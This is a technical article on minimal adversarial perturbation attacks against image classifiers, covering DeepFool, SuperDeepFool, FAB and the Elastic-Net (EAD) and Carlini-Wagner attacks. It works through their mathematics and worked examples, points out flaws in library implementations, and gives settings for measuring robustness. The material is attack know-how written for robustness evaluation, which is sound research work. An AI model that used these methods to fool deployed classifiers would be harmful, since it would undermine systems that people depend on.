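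DeepFool overestimates the distance more for some networks than for others, which distorts comparisons between them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region. Pooling raised the median distance measured with DeepFool from 0.40 to 0.90, but the distance measured with SuperDeepFool, the better attack, rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. DeepFool's results therefore suggest that pooling more than doubles robustness, when the gain measured with SuperDeepFool is about 30%.

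SuperDeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either. Its developers prove that DeepFool's steps converge to a boundary point if one is close enough and the gradient neither changes too quickly nor becomes too small. They prove separately that repeated projection either aligns the perturbation with the normal or shrinks it to zero. They have no proof for the two operations combined.

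### FAB: pixel limits and a pull towards the original

In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) keep DeepFool's linear approximation but change most of the rest of the method. Their attack, FAB, works for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

FAB's first change is to calculate the nearest point on the approximate boundary whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier clipping example, this gives the smallest valid perturbation in one calculation instead of several passes. The calculation takes about as long as sorting the pixels. If no valid image lies on the approximate boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the valid range closest to the boundary.

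FAB also pulls each step towards the original image. It projects both the current image x and the original x₀ onto the same approximate boundary and mixes the results:

new x = (1 − α)·P(x) + α·P(x₀)

Here P(x) is the nearest valid point to x on the approximate boundary. α is d/(d + d₀), where d and d₀ are the distances of x and x₀ from that boundary, and it is capped at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The linear approximation is reliable only near x, so the pull toward x₀ weakens as x approaches the boundary. FAB then lengthens both projections slightly, by 5% on those datasets, to help the image cross the boundary.

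Unlike DeepFool, FAB continues after the class changes. It saves the image if it is the closest misclassified one so far, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original, and carries on from there. It ends with a short search between the closest misclassified image and the original. It can also restart from random points near the original.

Starting from (1, 0) inside the circle, FAB's first success is at a distance of 1.575, slightly worse than DeepFool's. Its second and third are at 1.024 and 1.009.

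Croce and Hein tested the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five distortion limits each. Over the 30 cases, accuracy under ℓ2 attack averaged 56.1% with DeepFool and 35.6% with FAB using 100 restarts. FAB was almost as effective with ten restarts, at 36.4%. In the worst case, accuracy under DeepFool was 91.4 percentage points higher than under the best attack, so a nearly defenceless network appeared highly robust. Under ℓ∞, the averages were 58.8% with DeepFool and 45.5% with FAB.

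Croce and Hein also added the changes to DeepFool one at a time on an adversarially trained MNIST network. The pull towards the original image improved the results both with and without the backward step. They conclude that FAB avoids severe failures, but the later test on the robust MNIST network counts against that, because FAB's median distance there was more than twice SuperDeepFool's.

### What theory can say about the error

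Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a lower bound on the true distance, though from a simpler estimate than DeepFool's. They compute the gradient once, at the original image, and follow it in a straight line until it first meets the boundary. Call the length of this line t and the true distance d. Since the line ends on the boundary, d cannot exceed t. Their theorem adds that, for images close enough to the boundary,

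t/ρ ≤ d ≤ t

where ρ is a constant between √2 and 2.

The proof requires that, near the boundary, the gradient at the image points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and that the boundary is flat enough for the line to hit it soon. Both conditions hold within some distance σ of the boundary, which depends on ρ. The proven value of σ is largest at ρ ≈ 1.461, where it is about 0.135 times the ratio of the smallest gradient length to the largest second derivative near the boundary. For a linear classifier, the second derivative is zero, so the bound holds at any distance. For a very irregular network, σ may be close to zero.

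In the flat-boundary example, the line from (1, 0) along the first gradient is 1.118 long. The true distance is 1, which is within the range of 0.765 to 1.118 that the theorem would give if the image were close enough for it to apply.

The theorem also makes three assumptions about the classifier's score:

- It is infinitely differentiable.
- It is positive everywhere outside some large ball, which keeps the boundary finite in extent.
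- Its gradient is never zero on the boundary.

Brau and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not generally satisfy these assumptions, but argue that a suitable smooth function can replace the network over the range of real images. When there are more than two classes, they apply the method to each rival class and take the shortest line.

σ is the greater difficulty because nobody can calculate it exactly for an ordinary network. Brau and colleagues estimated it from test images, measuring each image's distance with a slow penalty method, DeepFool and a third attack and keeping the smallest result. For ρ ≈ 1.461, they estimated σ at 0.59 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, where the average distances were 1.17 and 0.28. Only about 11% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images they tested were close enough for the bound to apply. Among these, attacks still fooled the network on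 a few CIFAR-10 images with changes smaller than the supposed lower bound, so a bound based on an estimated σ is strong evidence but not a proof.

The same measurements show how far DeepFool was from the best known distance on small networks.

| Dataset | Best known average | DeepFool | Excess | Line along first gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.172 | 1.526 | 30% | 1.467 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.255 | 0.318 | 25% | 0.385 |
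| CIFAR-10 | 0.283 | 0.346 | 22% | 0.483 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.204 | 1.516 | 26% | 1.667 |

These excesses are much smaller than the threefold gap on WRN-28-10 and ResNet-50. Brau and colleagues used smaller networks and left out images far from the boundary, where the linear approximation is least accurate. DeepFool's distance was shorter than the straight-line distance on three of the four datasets, but the theorem covers only the straight-line distance. An evaluator can use t/1.461 as a conditional lower bound on the true distance and the smallest distance from any attack as the upper bound.

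### Targeted, sparse and universal versions

DeepFool is untargeted, but a small change makes it targeted. The attack always steps towards the boundary with the target class and stops when the network predicts that class. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built a targeted SuperDeepFool this way. It reached the target for 98.2% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a median distance of 0.22, compared with 0.11 for the untargeted attack. They have not explained why it failed on the remaining images.

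FAB's "targeted" version steps towards one chosen rival class at a time, usually one of the highest-scoring, to avoid computing a gradient for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Any wrong class still counts as a success, so the distances it finds are untargeted.

*SparseFool* (2018) looks for perturbations that alter few pixels. It treats the boundary as flat around the point that DeepFool finds. It then changes the most sensitive pixel as far as necessary, or until that pixel reaches black or white, and moves on to the next. If the class has not changed, it runs DeepFool again from the new image. The attack is fast, but altering few pixels does not guarantee a small total change. Croce and Hein found it weak under the ℓ1 norm, with an average accuracy of 64.5% under SparseFool and 29.5% under FAB.

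Another variant confines the perturbation to chosen directions, such as a band of image frequencies. DeepFool then uses only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) uses such perturbations to measure how far the boundary lies in different directions. It favours DeepFool because other attacks generally found very similar perturbations. The tests on larger networks support a less favourable judgement of DeepFool.

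A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. To build one, the algorithm goes through a set of images and adds the current pattern to each. If the network still predicts the original class, DeepFool finds a small further change that fools it, and the algorithm adds this change to the pattern. Whenever the pattern exceeds a set size, the algorithm shrinks it back to that size. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a success rate of about 70% for such patterns across different networks. DeepFool's overestimate of the distance matters less here, because the algorithm limits the pattern's size and success is measured by the share of images the pattern fools.

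## Setting up and solving the Elastic-Net attack

Unlike DeepFool, EAD takes the total distortion into account at every step, because it minimises misclassification loss and distortion together. For an original image x₀ and a target class t, Chen and colleagues solve this problem:

minimise c·f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂² subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

The loss f falls as the network comes closer to predicting t. The other two terms measure the distortion. The squared ℓ2 term has a fixed weight of 1, so c sets the relative weight of the loss and β sets that of the ℓ1 distortion.

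### The misclassification loss

To keep the logits apart from the loss f, write Zₖ(x) for the logit of class k. The targeted loss is

f(x, t) = max{ maxⱼ≠ₜ Zⱼ(x) − Zₜ(x), −κ }

If the target has a logit of 2 and the strongest other class has 5, the loss is 3. It reaches zero when the two tie and turns negative once the target leads, but it never falls below −κ. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling at the tie, while with κ = 3 it keeps falling until the target leads by 3, which takes a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner designed this loss and set κ to 0 to find the smallest distances. Higher values are mainly useful in transfer attacks.

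For an untargeted attack, with A as the correct class, the loss becomes

f(x) = max{ Z_A(x) − maxⱼ≠A Zⱼ(x), −κ }

This version moves the image towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, which may not be the class with the nearest boundary. In the earlier two-pixel example, the untargeted loss would move the image towards C, although B's boundary is nearer. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. For a network with ten classes, running all nine targeted attacks is practical.

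Carlini and Wagner chose the logit loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random cases. With random targets and the same handling of pixel limits, the logit loss succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also succeeded every time, but its average distortion was 4.35. Three losses built directly on softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases.

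As with DeepFool, the probabilities are hard to optimize because their gradient is tiny near the original image. Carlini and Wagner measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ there, so the image moves only if c is enormous. At the closest adversarial example, the gradient is about 2⁻¹, and the same c makes the attack loss overwhelm the distortion term. The target's logit rises almost linearly between the two images, so a single value of c can work throughout.

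### Where the elastic net comes from

Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced the elastic-net penalty in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, a paper on linear regression. They wanted to predict an outcome from many measurements, such as the activity of thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples. Ridge regression penalises the squared ℓ2 size of the coefficients and keeps every gene in the model. The lasso penalises their ℓ1 size and sets many of them to exactly zero, but it tends to keep only one gene from a group whose activity rises and falls together. Adding the two penalties gives a model that drops irrelevant genes and keeps related ones together.

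The exact zeros come from the slope of the ℓ1 penalty. If a is the change to one pixel, the slope of a² is 2a, which vanishes as a approaches zero. A tiny change therefore adds almost nothing to the squared penalty, and every pixel that helps the attack at all is changed slightly. The slope of β|a| has size β however small the change, so a pixel stays at its original value unless changing it lowers the rest of the objective by more than β per unit.

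Zou and Hastie give a formula for the simplest case, uncorrelated predictors. Let v be the coefficient from ordinary regression, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the weights on the ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties. Ridge regression divides v by 1 + λ₂. The lasso moves v towards zero by λ₁/2, stopping if it reaches zero. The elastic net applies the lasso step, then divides the result by 1 + λ₂. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, a coefficient of 3 becomes 1.5 under ridge regression, 2 under the lasso and 1 under the elastic net. A coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.4 under ridge regression and zero under the other two.

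The squared term is also useful in an attack. Suppose two pixels affect the logits equally. Changing one by 0.2 or both by 0.1 gives the same ℓ1 size, but the squared ℓ2 size is 0.04 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The elastic net therefore splits the change evenly, whereas an ℓ1 penalty alone would not favor any particular split.

### Trading ℓ2 distortion for ℓ1 distortion

Class B from the two-pixel example shows how β changes the solution. B trails by 10 with a gradient difference of (3, 4), so changes of a and b to the two pixels reach its boundary when 3a + 4b = 10. Among the points on that line, the attack needs the one that minimises

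β(a + b) + a² + b², with a, b ≥ 0

While both pixels change, the last bit of progress must cost the same on each, or shifting some of the change to the cheaper pixel would lower the total. One more unit on the first pixel costs 2a + β and closes 3 units of the gap. One more on the second costs 2b + β and closes 4. Setting (2a + β)/3 equal to (2b + β)/4 and combining this with 3a + 4b = 10 gives

a = 1.2 − 0.08β and b = 1.6 + 0.06β

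The first pixel's change reaches zero at β = 15 and stays there for any larger β.

| β | Perturbation (a, b) | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 | 2 |
| 5 | (0.8, 1.9) | 2.7 | 2.06 |
| 15 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Increasing β moves the solution from DeepFool's ℓ2 step (first row) to its ℓ1 step (last row). The β values here are large only because the example has no pixel limits and the changes exceed 1. For images with pixels between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues mostly used β = 0.001.

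### The Carlini-Wagner attack as a special case

With β = 0, EAD has the same objective as the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack but minimizes it differently. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w. They then adjust w freely with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable.

The choice of solver makes a large difference only when the objective includes the ℓ1 term (β > 0). On 1,000 MNIST digits with random targets, Chen and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.972 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.953 for EAD with β = 0. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut EAD's average ℓ1 distortion from 22.63 to 13.56. With the tanh method, the same increase cut it only from 22.46 to 22.27.

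On CIFAR-10, the same increase in β lowered the tanh method's average ℓ1 distortion by about 15%, compared with about 40% for EAD. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they call the tanh method insensitive to β.

They blame the kink in the ℓ1 penalty at zero, which gradient methods handle poorly. Suppose a pixel has changed by 0.0003 and the penalty's gradient moves it back by 0.001 per step. The first step takes the change to −0.0007 and the next returns it to 0.0003, so the change never settles at zero.

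### The gradient step and the thresholding step

EAD avoids the kink by using gradients only for the smooth part of the objective:

g(x) = c·f(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

Its gradient is c·∇f(x, t) + 2(x − x₀). The first term pushes the image towards the target class, and the second pulls it back towards the original. While the target's lead is below κ, ∇f is the gradient of the strongest rival's logit minus the gradient of the target's logit, and one backward pass computes it for any number of classes. Once the lead exceeds κ, ∇f is zero and only the pull towards the original remains. The image then drifts back until the lead falls below κ and the loss takes effect again.

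Each iteration moves the image by −α∇g(x), where α is the step size, and then applies the ℓ1 penalty through shrinkage-thresholding. If z is a pixel's value after the gradient step and x₀ its original value, the rule is:

- If z is within β of x₀, reset the pixel to x₀.
- If z is above x₀ by more than β, subtract β and cap the result at 1.
- If z is below x₀ by more than β, add β and raise any negative result to 0.

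The next table applies the rule to three pixels with β = 0.001.

| Original value | Change so far | Value after gradient step | Value after thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | −0.004 | 0.196 | 0.197 |
| 0.98 | +0.03 | 1.01 | 1 |

The first change is smaller than β, so the pixel returns to exactly its original value. The second change shrinks from 0.004 to 0.003. The third pixel's value shrinks to 1.009 and is then clipped to the upper limit.

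For each pixel, this rule gives the exact value between 0 and 1 that minimises half the squared distance to z plus β times the distance to x₀. This calculation is called a proximal step. Because it includes the pixel limits, EAD doesn't need the tanh substitution or a separate clipping step. When β = 0, the rule simply clips z to the range from 0 to 1.

### A mismatch in the threshold

The method is much older than EAD. Beck and Teboulle (2009) analyse it in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, with sharpening blurred images as one application, and call the basic version ISTA. Each step replaces the smooth part of the objective with a linear approximation, adds a penalty of 1/(2α) times the squared distance from the current point, and minimises the result together with the ℓ1 term. In their derivation, the threshold is the step size times the ℓ1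 weight, which would be αβ for EAD.

Chen and colleagues threshold by β alone, and their proof that the step solves the stated problem also leaves out the step size α. The Torchattacks source code thresholds by β alone too. When a changed pixel settles inside the limits, the gradient step must exactly cancel the shrinkage, so α times the slope of g at that pixel has size β, and the slope has size β/α. At a true minimum of the stated objective, the slope would have size β, so the algorithm behaves as if the ℓ1 weight were β/α. With β = 0.001 and the initial step size of 0.01, the effective weight is 0.1, a hundred times the nominal one, and it rises further as α shrinks during the run.

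The images EAD finds are still adversarial, and their distances are still upper bounds. However, the images do not minimise the published objective, and a version of EAD that thresholds by αβ would need a different β to give similar results.

### Momentum

ISTA is slow, so EAD uses the accelerated version, FISTA. It keeps a second image y, which runs slightly ahead of x in the direction of the latest move:

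y = x_new + k/(k + 3)·(x_new − x_old)

Here k counts the iterations from zero. The next gradient step starts from y instead of x. The factor k/(k + 3) is 0 in the first iteration, 0.75 in the tenth and close to 1 after a few hundred. If the second pixel in the table went from 0.20 to 0.197 in the tenth iteration, its value in y would be 0.197 − 0.75 × 0.003 = 0.19475. The third pixel, which went from 0.98 to 1, would be 1.015 in y. EAD can therefore compute gradients at points slightly outside the valid range, but it tests and saves only x, which always stays within that range.

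Beck and Teboulle prove that after k iterations, the gap between ISTA's objective value and the minimum is at most proportional to 1/k, and FISTA's is at most proportional to 1/k². After 100 iterations, their bound for FISTA is about 25 times tighter. In one of their deblurring tests, FISTA reached a lower value in 100 iterations than ISTA did in 1,000.

These proofs assume that the objective is convex, so every local minimum is also global, and that the gradient of its smooth part changes gradually. A neural network's loss is not convex, and the logit loss has kinks where the strongest rival class changes. EAD may therefore settle in a local minimum, and momentum may carry it past a good image. Carlini and Wagner recommend restarting their own attack from random points near the original to reduce the risk of settling in a local minimum, but EAD's published algorithm always starts at x₀.

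### Why the attack must search for c

The two-pixel example also shows what c does. With κ = 0 and β = 0, the objective for target B is

c·max(10 − 3a − 4b, 0) + a² + b²

For c below 0.8, the minimum is at (1.5c, 2c), which is short of the boundary. At c = 0.5, the perturbation is (0.75, 1) and B gains only 6.25 of the required 10. For c of 0.8 or more, the minimum stays at the correct answer, (1.2, 1.6).

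The attack needs a larger c when β is larger, with c = 2.2 for β = 5 and c = 5 for β = 15. With β = 5 and c = 1, the attack changes neither pixel, because changing even the more sensitive pixel by one unit would lower the loss term by 4 but raise the ℓ1 term by 5.

A very large c would do no harm in this example, but it does on a neural network. Carlini and Wagner found that a large c makes the first steps reduce the loss as fast as possible and ignore the distortion, so the search ends at a poor solution. On MNIST, their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger distortions. They recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of that from the best c in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

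### The full loop

The necessary c differs from image to image, so EAD runs the solver several times for each one. With the settings of Chen and colleagues, the whole attack is:

1. Set c = 0.001, with a lower bound of 0 and no upper bound yet.
2. Set x and y to the original image x₀.
3. Compute the gradient of g at y and take a step of size α against it.
4. Apply shrinkage-thresholding and the pixel limits to get the new x.
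5. Compute the new y from the last two versions of x.
6. Classify x. If the attack has succeeded and x has the least distortion of all successes so far, save it.
7. Repeat lines 3 to 6 until the solver has run 1,000 iterations.
8. If any of those iterations succeeded, make c the new upper bound. Otherwise make it the new lower bound.
9. Set c to the midpoint of the two bounds, or multiply it by 10 if there is still no upper bound.
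10. Return to line 2 until the attack has tried nine values of c, then output the saved image.

If an image needs c to be at least 0.8, the search tries 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and succeeds at 1. It then tries 0.55, 0.775, 0.8875, 0.831 and 0.803. If every value fails, the ninth and last value tried is 100,000.

Line 6 can measure distortion in two ways. The EN rule uses β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², and the ℓ1 rule uses ‖x − x₀‖₁ alone. Suppose β = 5 and the successful perturbations are (0.8, 1.9) and (0, 2.5). Their elastic-net distortions are 17.75 and 18.75, so the EN rule selects the first, while the ℓ1 rule selects the second because their ℓ1 distortions are 2.7 and 2.5.

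The attack compares all successful images, including those from the middle of a run, because the image can cross the boundary many times and may end on the side where the attack fails. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a simpler outer loop for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares one image per value of c and keeps the one with the least ℓ2 distortion.

### What the loop costs and where code departs from it

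Nine runs of 1,000 iterations require 9,000 gradients per image. Torchattacks also runs a second forward pass in each iteration to classify the new x, so the total is 27,000 passes if no run stops early. A DeepFool run of two iterations with ten candidates takes 24 passes. One way to save computation, suggested in IBM's *EAD-Attack*, the code that accompanies the original paper, is to fix c at a large value and run the solver once. This cuts the number of passes to a ninth, but Carlini and Wagner's findings imply that the distances will be larger. A single run is therefore better suited to tests that only need successful examples than to measuring the minimum distance.

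For each new value of c, the published algorithm returns to the original image x₀ in line 2, but Torchattacks starts from the point where the previous run ended. If that point is already across the boundary, the first iteration may succeed even though the new c is too small to cross it from x₀. The saved image is still an adversarial example, but the search may use its remaining runs on values of c that are too low.

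The code's success test also has a flaw when κ is above zero. For each image, the code should subtract κ from the logit of that image's target class and check whether that class still has the highest logit. When it attacks a batch, it instead subtracts κ from the logits of all the batch's target classes. An image can then pass even though its target class leads another image's target class by less than κ. Attacking one image at a time avoids the problem.

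When every value of c fails, Torchattacks returns the original image unchanged. Averaging the distances of all returned images would then count each failure as a perturbation of size zero, making the network look less robust than the attack has shown. As with DeepFool, reclassifying every returned image identifies these failures.

Rounding pixel values to 256 levels can undo a successful EAD attack, as it can with DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner round their images and, if the attack then fails, change one pixel at a time by whole levels until it works again. This repair never failed in their tests. Evaluators can use the same procedure after EAD, as long as they measure the distortion again afterwards.

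## Choosing the Elastic-Net attack's settings

EAD's user has to choose the ℓ1 weight β, the rule for picking the final image, and the length of the search. The success rate doesn't help much in choosing the first two, because the attack succeeds on nearly every undefended image whatever their values, but they do change the distances between the original and altered images.

### The ℓ1 weight

Chen and colleagues varied β on 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a random wrong class as the target for each image. The table gives average distortions under the EN rule.

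| β | MNIST ℓ1 | MNIST ℓ2 | MNIST ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 | 13.39 | 0.392 | 0.045 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 | 10.40 | 0.414 | 0.058 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| 0.005 | 14.49 | 2.261 | 0.772 | 8.46 | 0.619 | 0.145 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 | 8.11 | 0.741 | 0.209 |
| 0.05 | 13.38 | 2.712 | 0.919 | 7.74 | 1.075 | 0.426 |

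On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowers ℓ1 distortion but increases ℓ2 distortion by 23%. Raising β further barely lowers ℓ1 distortion, while ℓ2 distortion keeps increasing.

Chen and colleagues chose β = 0.001 because it reduced the ℓ1 distortion a lot and kept the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortions comparable to their values at β = 0. That is a fair description of the results on MNIST, where ℓ2 rose by less than 3%, but on CIFAR-10 ℓ2 rose by 28% and ℓ∞ more than doubled.

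A larger β does not always lower the ℓ1 distortion. On CIFAR-10, the distortion rises slightly under the EN rule as β increases from 0.001 to 0.005. The rise is much clearer under the ℓ1 rule, where the average falls from 6.13 at β = 0.001 to 5.15 at 0.005, then climbs to 5.28 at 0.01 and 6.57 at 0.05. It is largest for the most difficult wrong class of each image, where the ℓ1 distortion goes from 7.98 at β = 0.005 to 12.81 at 0.05.

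Chen and colleagues blame excessive shrinking and thresholding, and the pixel values support this explanation. With β = 0.05, every iteration resets any pixel that is within 0.05 of its original value (about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file). With β = 0, the largest change to any pixel averaged only 0.045. The threshold is therefore larger than the largest change the attack typically makes without it, so only a few strongly altered pixels can stay changed.

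### The rule for the final image

The next table compares the two rules at β = 0.001, again with random targets. The ImageNet figures come from attacks on the Inception-v3 network using 100 images.

| Dataset | Rule | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EN | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | EN | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 6.13 | 0.617 | 0.171 |
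| ImageNet | EN | 69.47 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| ImageNet | ℓ1 | 40.90 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

The ℓ1 rule lowers the ℓ1 distortion by 19% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it raises the ℓ2 distortion by only 2%.

The gap is this wide because β is so small that the ℓ1 distortion hardly affects the EN rule's choice. For a typical MNIST result, β times the ℓ1 distortion is 0.001 × 17.4 ≈ 0.017, while the squared ℓ2 distortion is about 4. The ℓ1 part is less than half a percent of the total, so the EN rule in effect picks the image with the least ℓ2 distortion. The ℓ1 rule is therefore the better choice for reporting an ℓ1 distance.

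Changing the rule can also work better than raising β. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 rule with β = 0.0001 gives an ℓ1 distortion of 7.70 and an ℓ2 distortion of 0.472, both lower than the EN rule gives at β = 0.001. The EN rule needs β = 0.05 to reach a similar ℓ1 distortion of 7.74, and its ℓ2 distortion is then more than twice as large.

The rule affects only which successful image the attack keeps, not the search itself, so a single run can save both images without extra queries.

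Even with the ℓ1 rule, β = 0.001 gives average ℓ1 distances about 20% larger than the best in the tests. The best averages were 11.59 on MNIST, at β = 0.05, and 5.15 on CIFAR-10, at β = 0.005. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest distance that fools the classifier, so an evaluator can run several values of β, such as 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, and keep the smallest distance for each image.

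### How long to search

With Chen and colleagues' settings, the full search computes up to 9,000 gradients per image. The step size follows a square-root decay during each run.

IBM archived the original code in July 2024, and the developers had tested it with only two early versions of TensorFlow, so most users today will run a library's version. The libraries' defaults differ widely. *advertorch / attacks / ead.py* (Araujo, 2019), in the PyTorch attack library advertorch, uses a hundred times as many iterations as Torchattacks and a larger β.

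| Setting | Chen and colleagues | Torchattacks | advertorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Values of c | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| First c | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Iterations for each c | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| First step size | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Most gradients per image | 9,000 | 900 | 90,000 |

Two people who each report "EAD with default settings" may therefore differ a hundredfold in computation and tenfold in β.

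*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compares longer and shorter EAD runs on MNIST. With nine values of c and 1,000 iterations each, EAD succeeded on 97.76% of images at an ℓ1 distance of 19.19. With 100 iterations each, it succeeded on 97.18% at a distance of 21.94. The shorter run used about a sixth of the forward and backward passes, but its distance was 14% larger. That increase may be acceptable for finding adversarial examples quickly, but not for measuring the minimum distance.

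The longer search needed 2,516 backward passes per image, far fewer than the 9,000 in nine full runs, so many of the runs must have stopped early. Torchattacks turns on early stopping by default. It checks the total loss ten times per run and ends the run unless the loss has fallen by at least one part in a million since the previous check. The code sums the loss over the whole batch, so an image's result can depend on the other images attacked with it. Early stopping is off by default in advertorch.

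### What the threshold does to β

EAD leaves the step size α out of its threshold, so its effective ℓ1 weight is β/α, not β. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this difference, which follows from algebra rather than from their experiments.

To see how much this matters, let a be the increase in one pixel's value, and suppose that each unit of increase lowers the misclassification term, including its factor c, by p. The stated objective, −p·a + a² + β·a, is smallest at a = (p − β)/2, or at zero if p is smaller than β. EAD instead settles at a = (p − β/α)/2, or at zero if p is smaller than β/α. Momentum does not affect this result, because it is zero once the image stops changing.

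With the default values, β/α starts at 0.1. If p = 0.3, the stated objective has its minimum at a = 0.1495, but EAD settles at a = 0.1. If p = 0.08, the stated minimum is at a = 0.0395, but EAD leaves the pixel unchanged. Its first gradient step moves the pixel by 0.0008, and thresholding undoes this step and every later one.

The weight also grows during the run because the step size shrinks. Torchattacks and advertorch both multiply the initial step size by √(1 − k/K), where k is the number of completed iterations and K the total. With K = 1,000 and the default β and α, the effective weight is 0.14 halfway through, 0.2 after three quarters, and about 3.2 at the last step. A pixel with a net push of 0.5 from the smooth part of the objective starts to move back towards its original value in the last 40 iterations. With advertorch's own defaults, the effective weight starts at 1 and ends at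 100.

A threshold of 0.1 also affects small values of c. At the original image the distortion terms are zero, so a pixel can start moving only if c times its entry in the loss gradient is larger than 0.1 in size. Suppose the largest entry is 0.5. The runs at c = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 then leave the image unchanged, which wastes three of the search's nine runs. With the standard threshold, only the first run would be wasted. Starting at c = 0.1 avoids most of these wasted runs and does no harm if that value is too high, because the search can still halve it.

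### A second look at the tanh comparison

The extra weight changes how to interpret the comparison with the tanh method, whose results hardly changed with β on MNIST. Chen and colleagues saw the same with three other gradient optimisers and concluded that the tanh approach is inadequate for this objective.

The tanh method, however, applies β at its stated value. On MNIST, even β = 0.01 adds only about 5% to the distortion being minimised, so it should hardly change a correct solver's results. On CIFAR-10, where perturbations are much smaller, the ℓ1 part at β = 0.01 is about 40% of the total, which would explain why β affected the tanh method's results more there.

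We can check this directly by using the published averages to compute β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², the distortion that both methods are designed to minimise.

| Dataset | β | Tanh method | EAD, EN rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 4.33 | 5.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The tanh method has the lower value in every row, and on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.01 its value is less than half of EAD's. These values are estimates, because the square of an average differs from the average of the squares, but that difference can't easily explain the larger gaps. The tanh method was therefore better at minimizing the published objective. The kink in the ℓ1 penalty may still keep the tanh method from setting changes to exactly zero, but much of EAD's advantage in ℓ1 distortion probably comes from its heavier ℓ1 weight.

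A heavier weight is useful for finding small ℓ1 distances, so this does not make EAD a poor ℓ1 attack. But the same β can have different effects in different implementations. A version that thresholds by αβ would need β of about 0.1 to match the first steps of the published algorithm at 0.001. In the published algorithm, halving the step size α also doubles the pull towards the original image. Before comparing values of β, users should check whether the code's threshold includes the step size.

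### Signs of a bad run

If the attack fails at every value of c, the fault is usually in the gradients or the code. By the ninth value, c is 100,000, and a pixel starts moving if its gradient entry is larger than one millionth. If the image still has not changed, its gradient is practically zero. The user may have passed the attack softmax probabilities instead of logits, or the model may include a step that blocks gradients. Like Torchattacks, advertorch returns the original image when the attack fails at every value of c.

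Torchattacks has another flaw that can make targeted attacks fail. To read the target's logit, the code sets all other logits to zero and takes the maximum. If the target's logit is negative, the maximum is zero, and the target contributes nothing to the gradient. The attack then lowers the strongest rival's logit without directly raising the target's. Araujo's code takes the sum instead of the maximum, which also gives the right value for negative logits. It also starts from the original image for each value of c and applies κ correctly to each image in a batch.

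The query limit can also cause failures. Cinà and colleagues gave every attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so their results don't show how EAD performs with its full 9,000 gradients. They used each library's default settings. Their optimality score is 100% if, on every image, an attack matches the smallest distance that any tested attack found. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, Foolbox's version of EAD scored 70% and succeeded on every image, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version scored 53.3% and succeeded on 85.2%. Foolbox's version made one backward pass for each forward pass and the Toolbox's made about five, so the Toolbox's could complete far fewer iterations within the limit.

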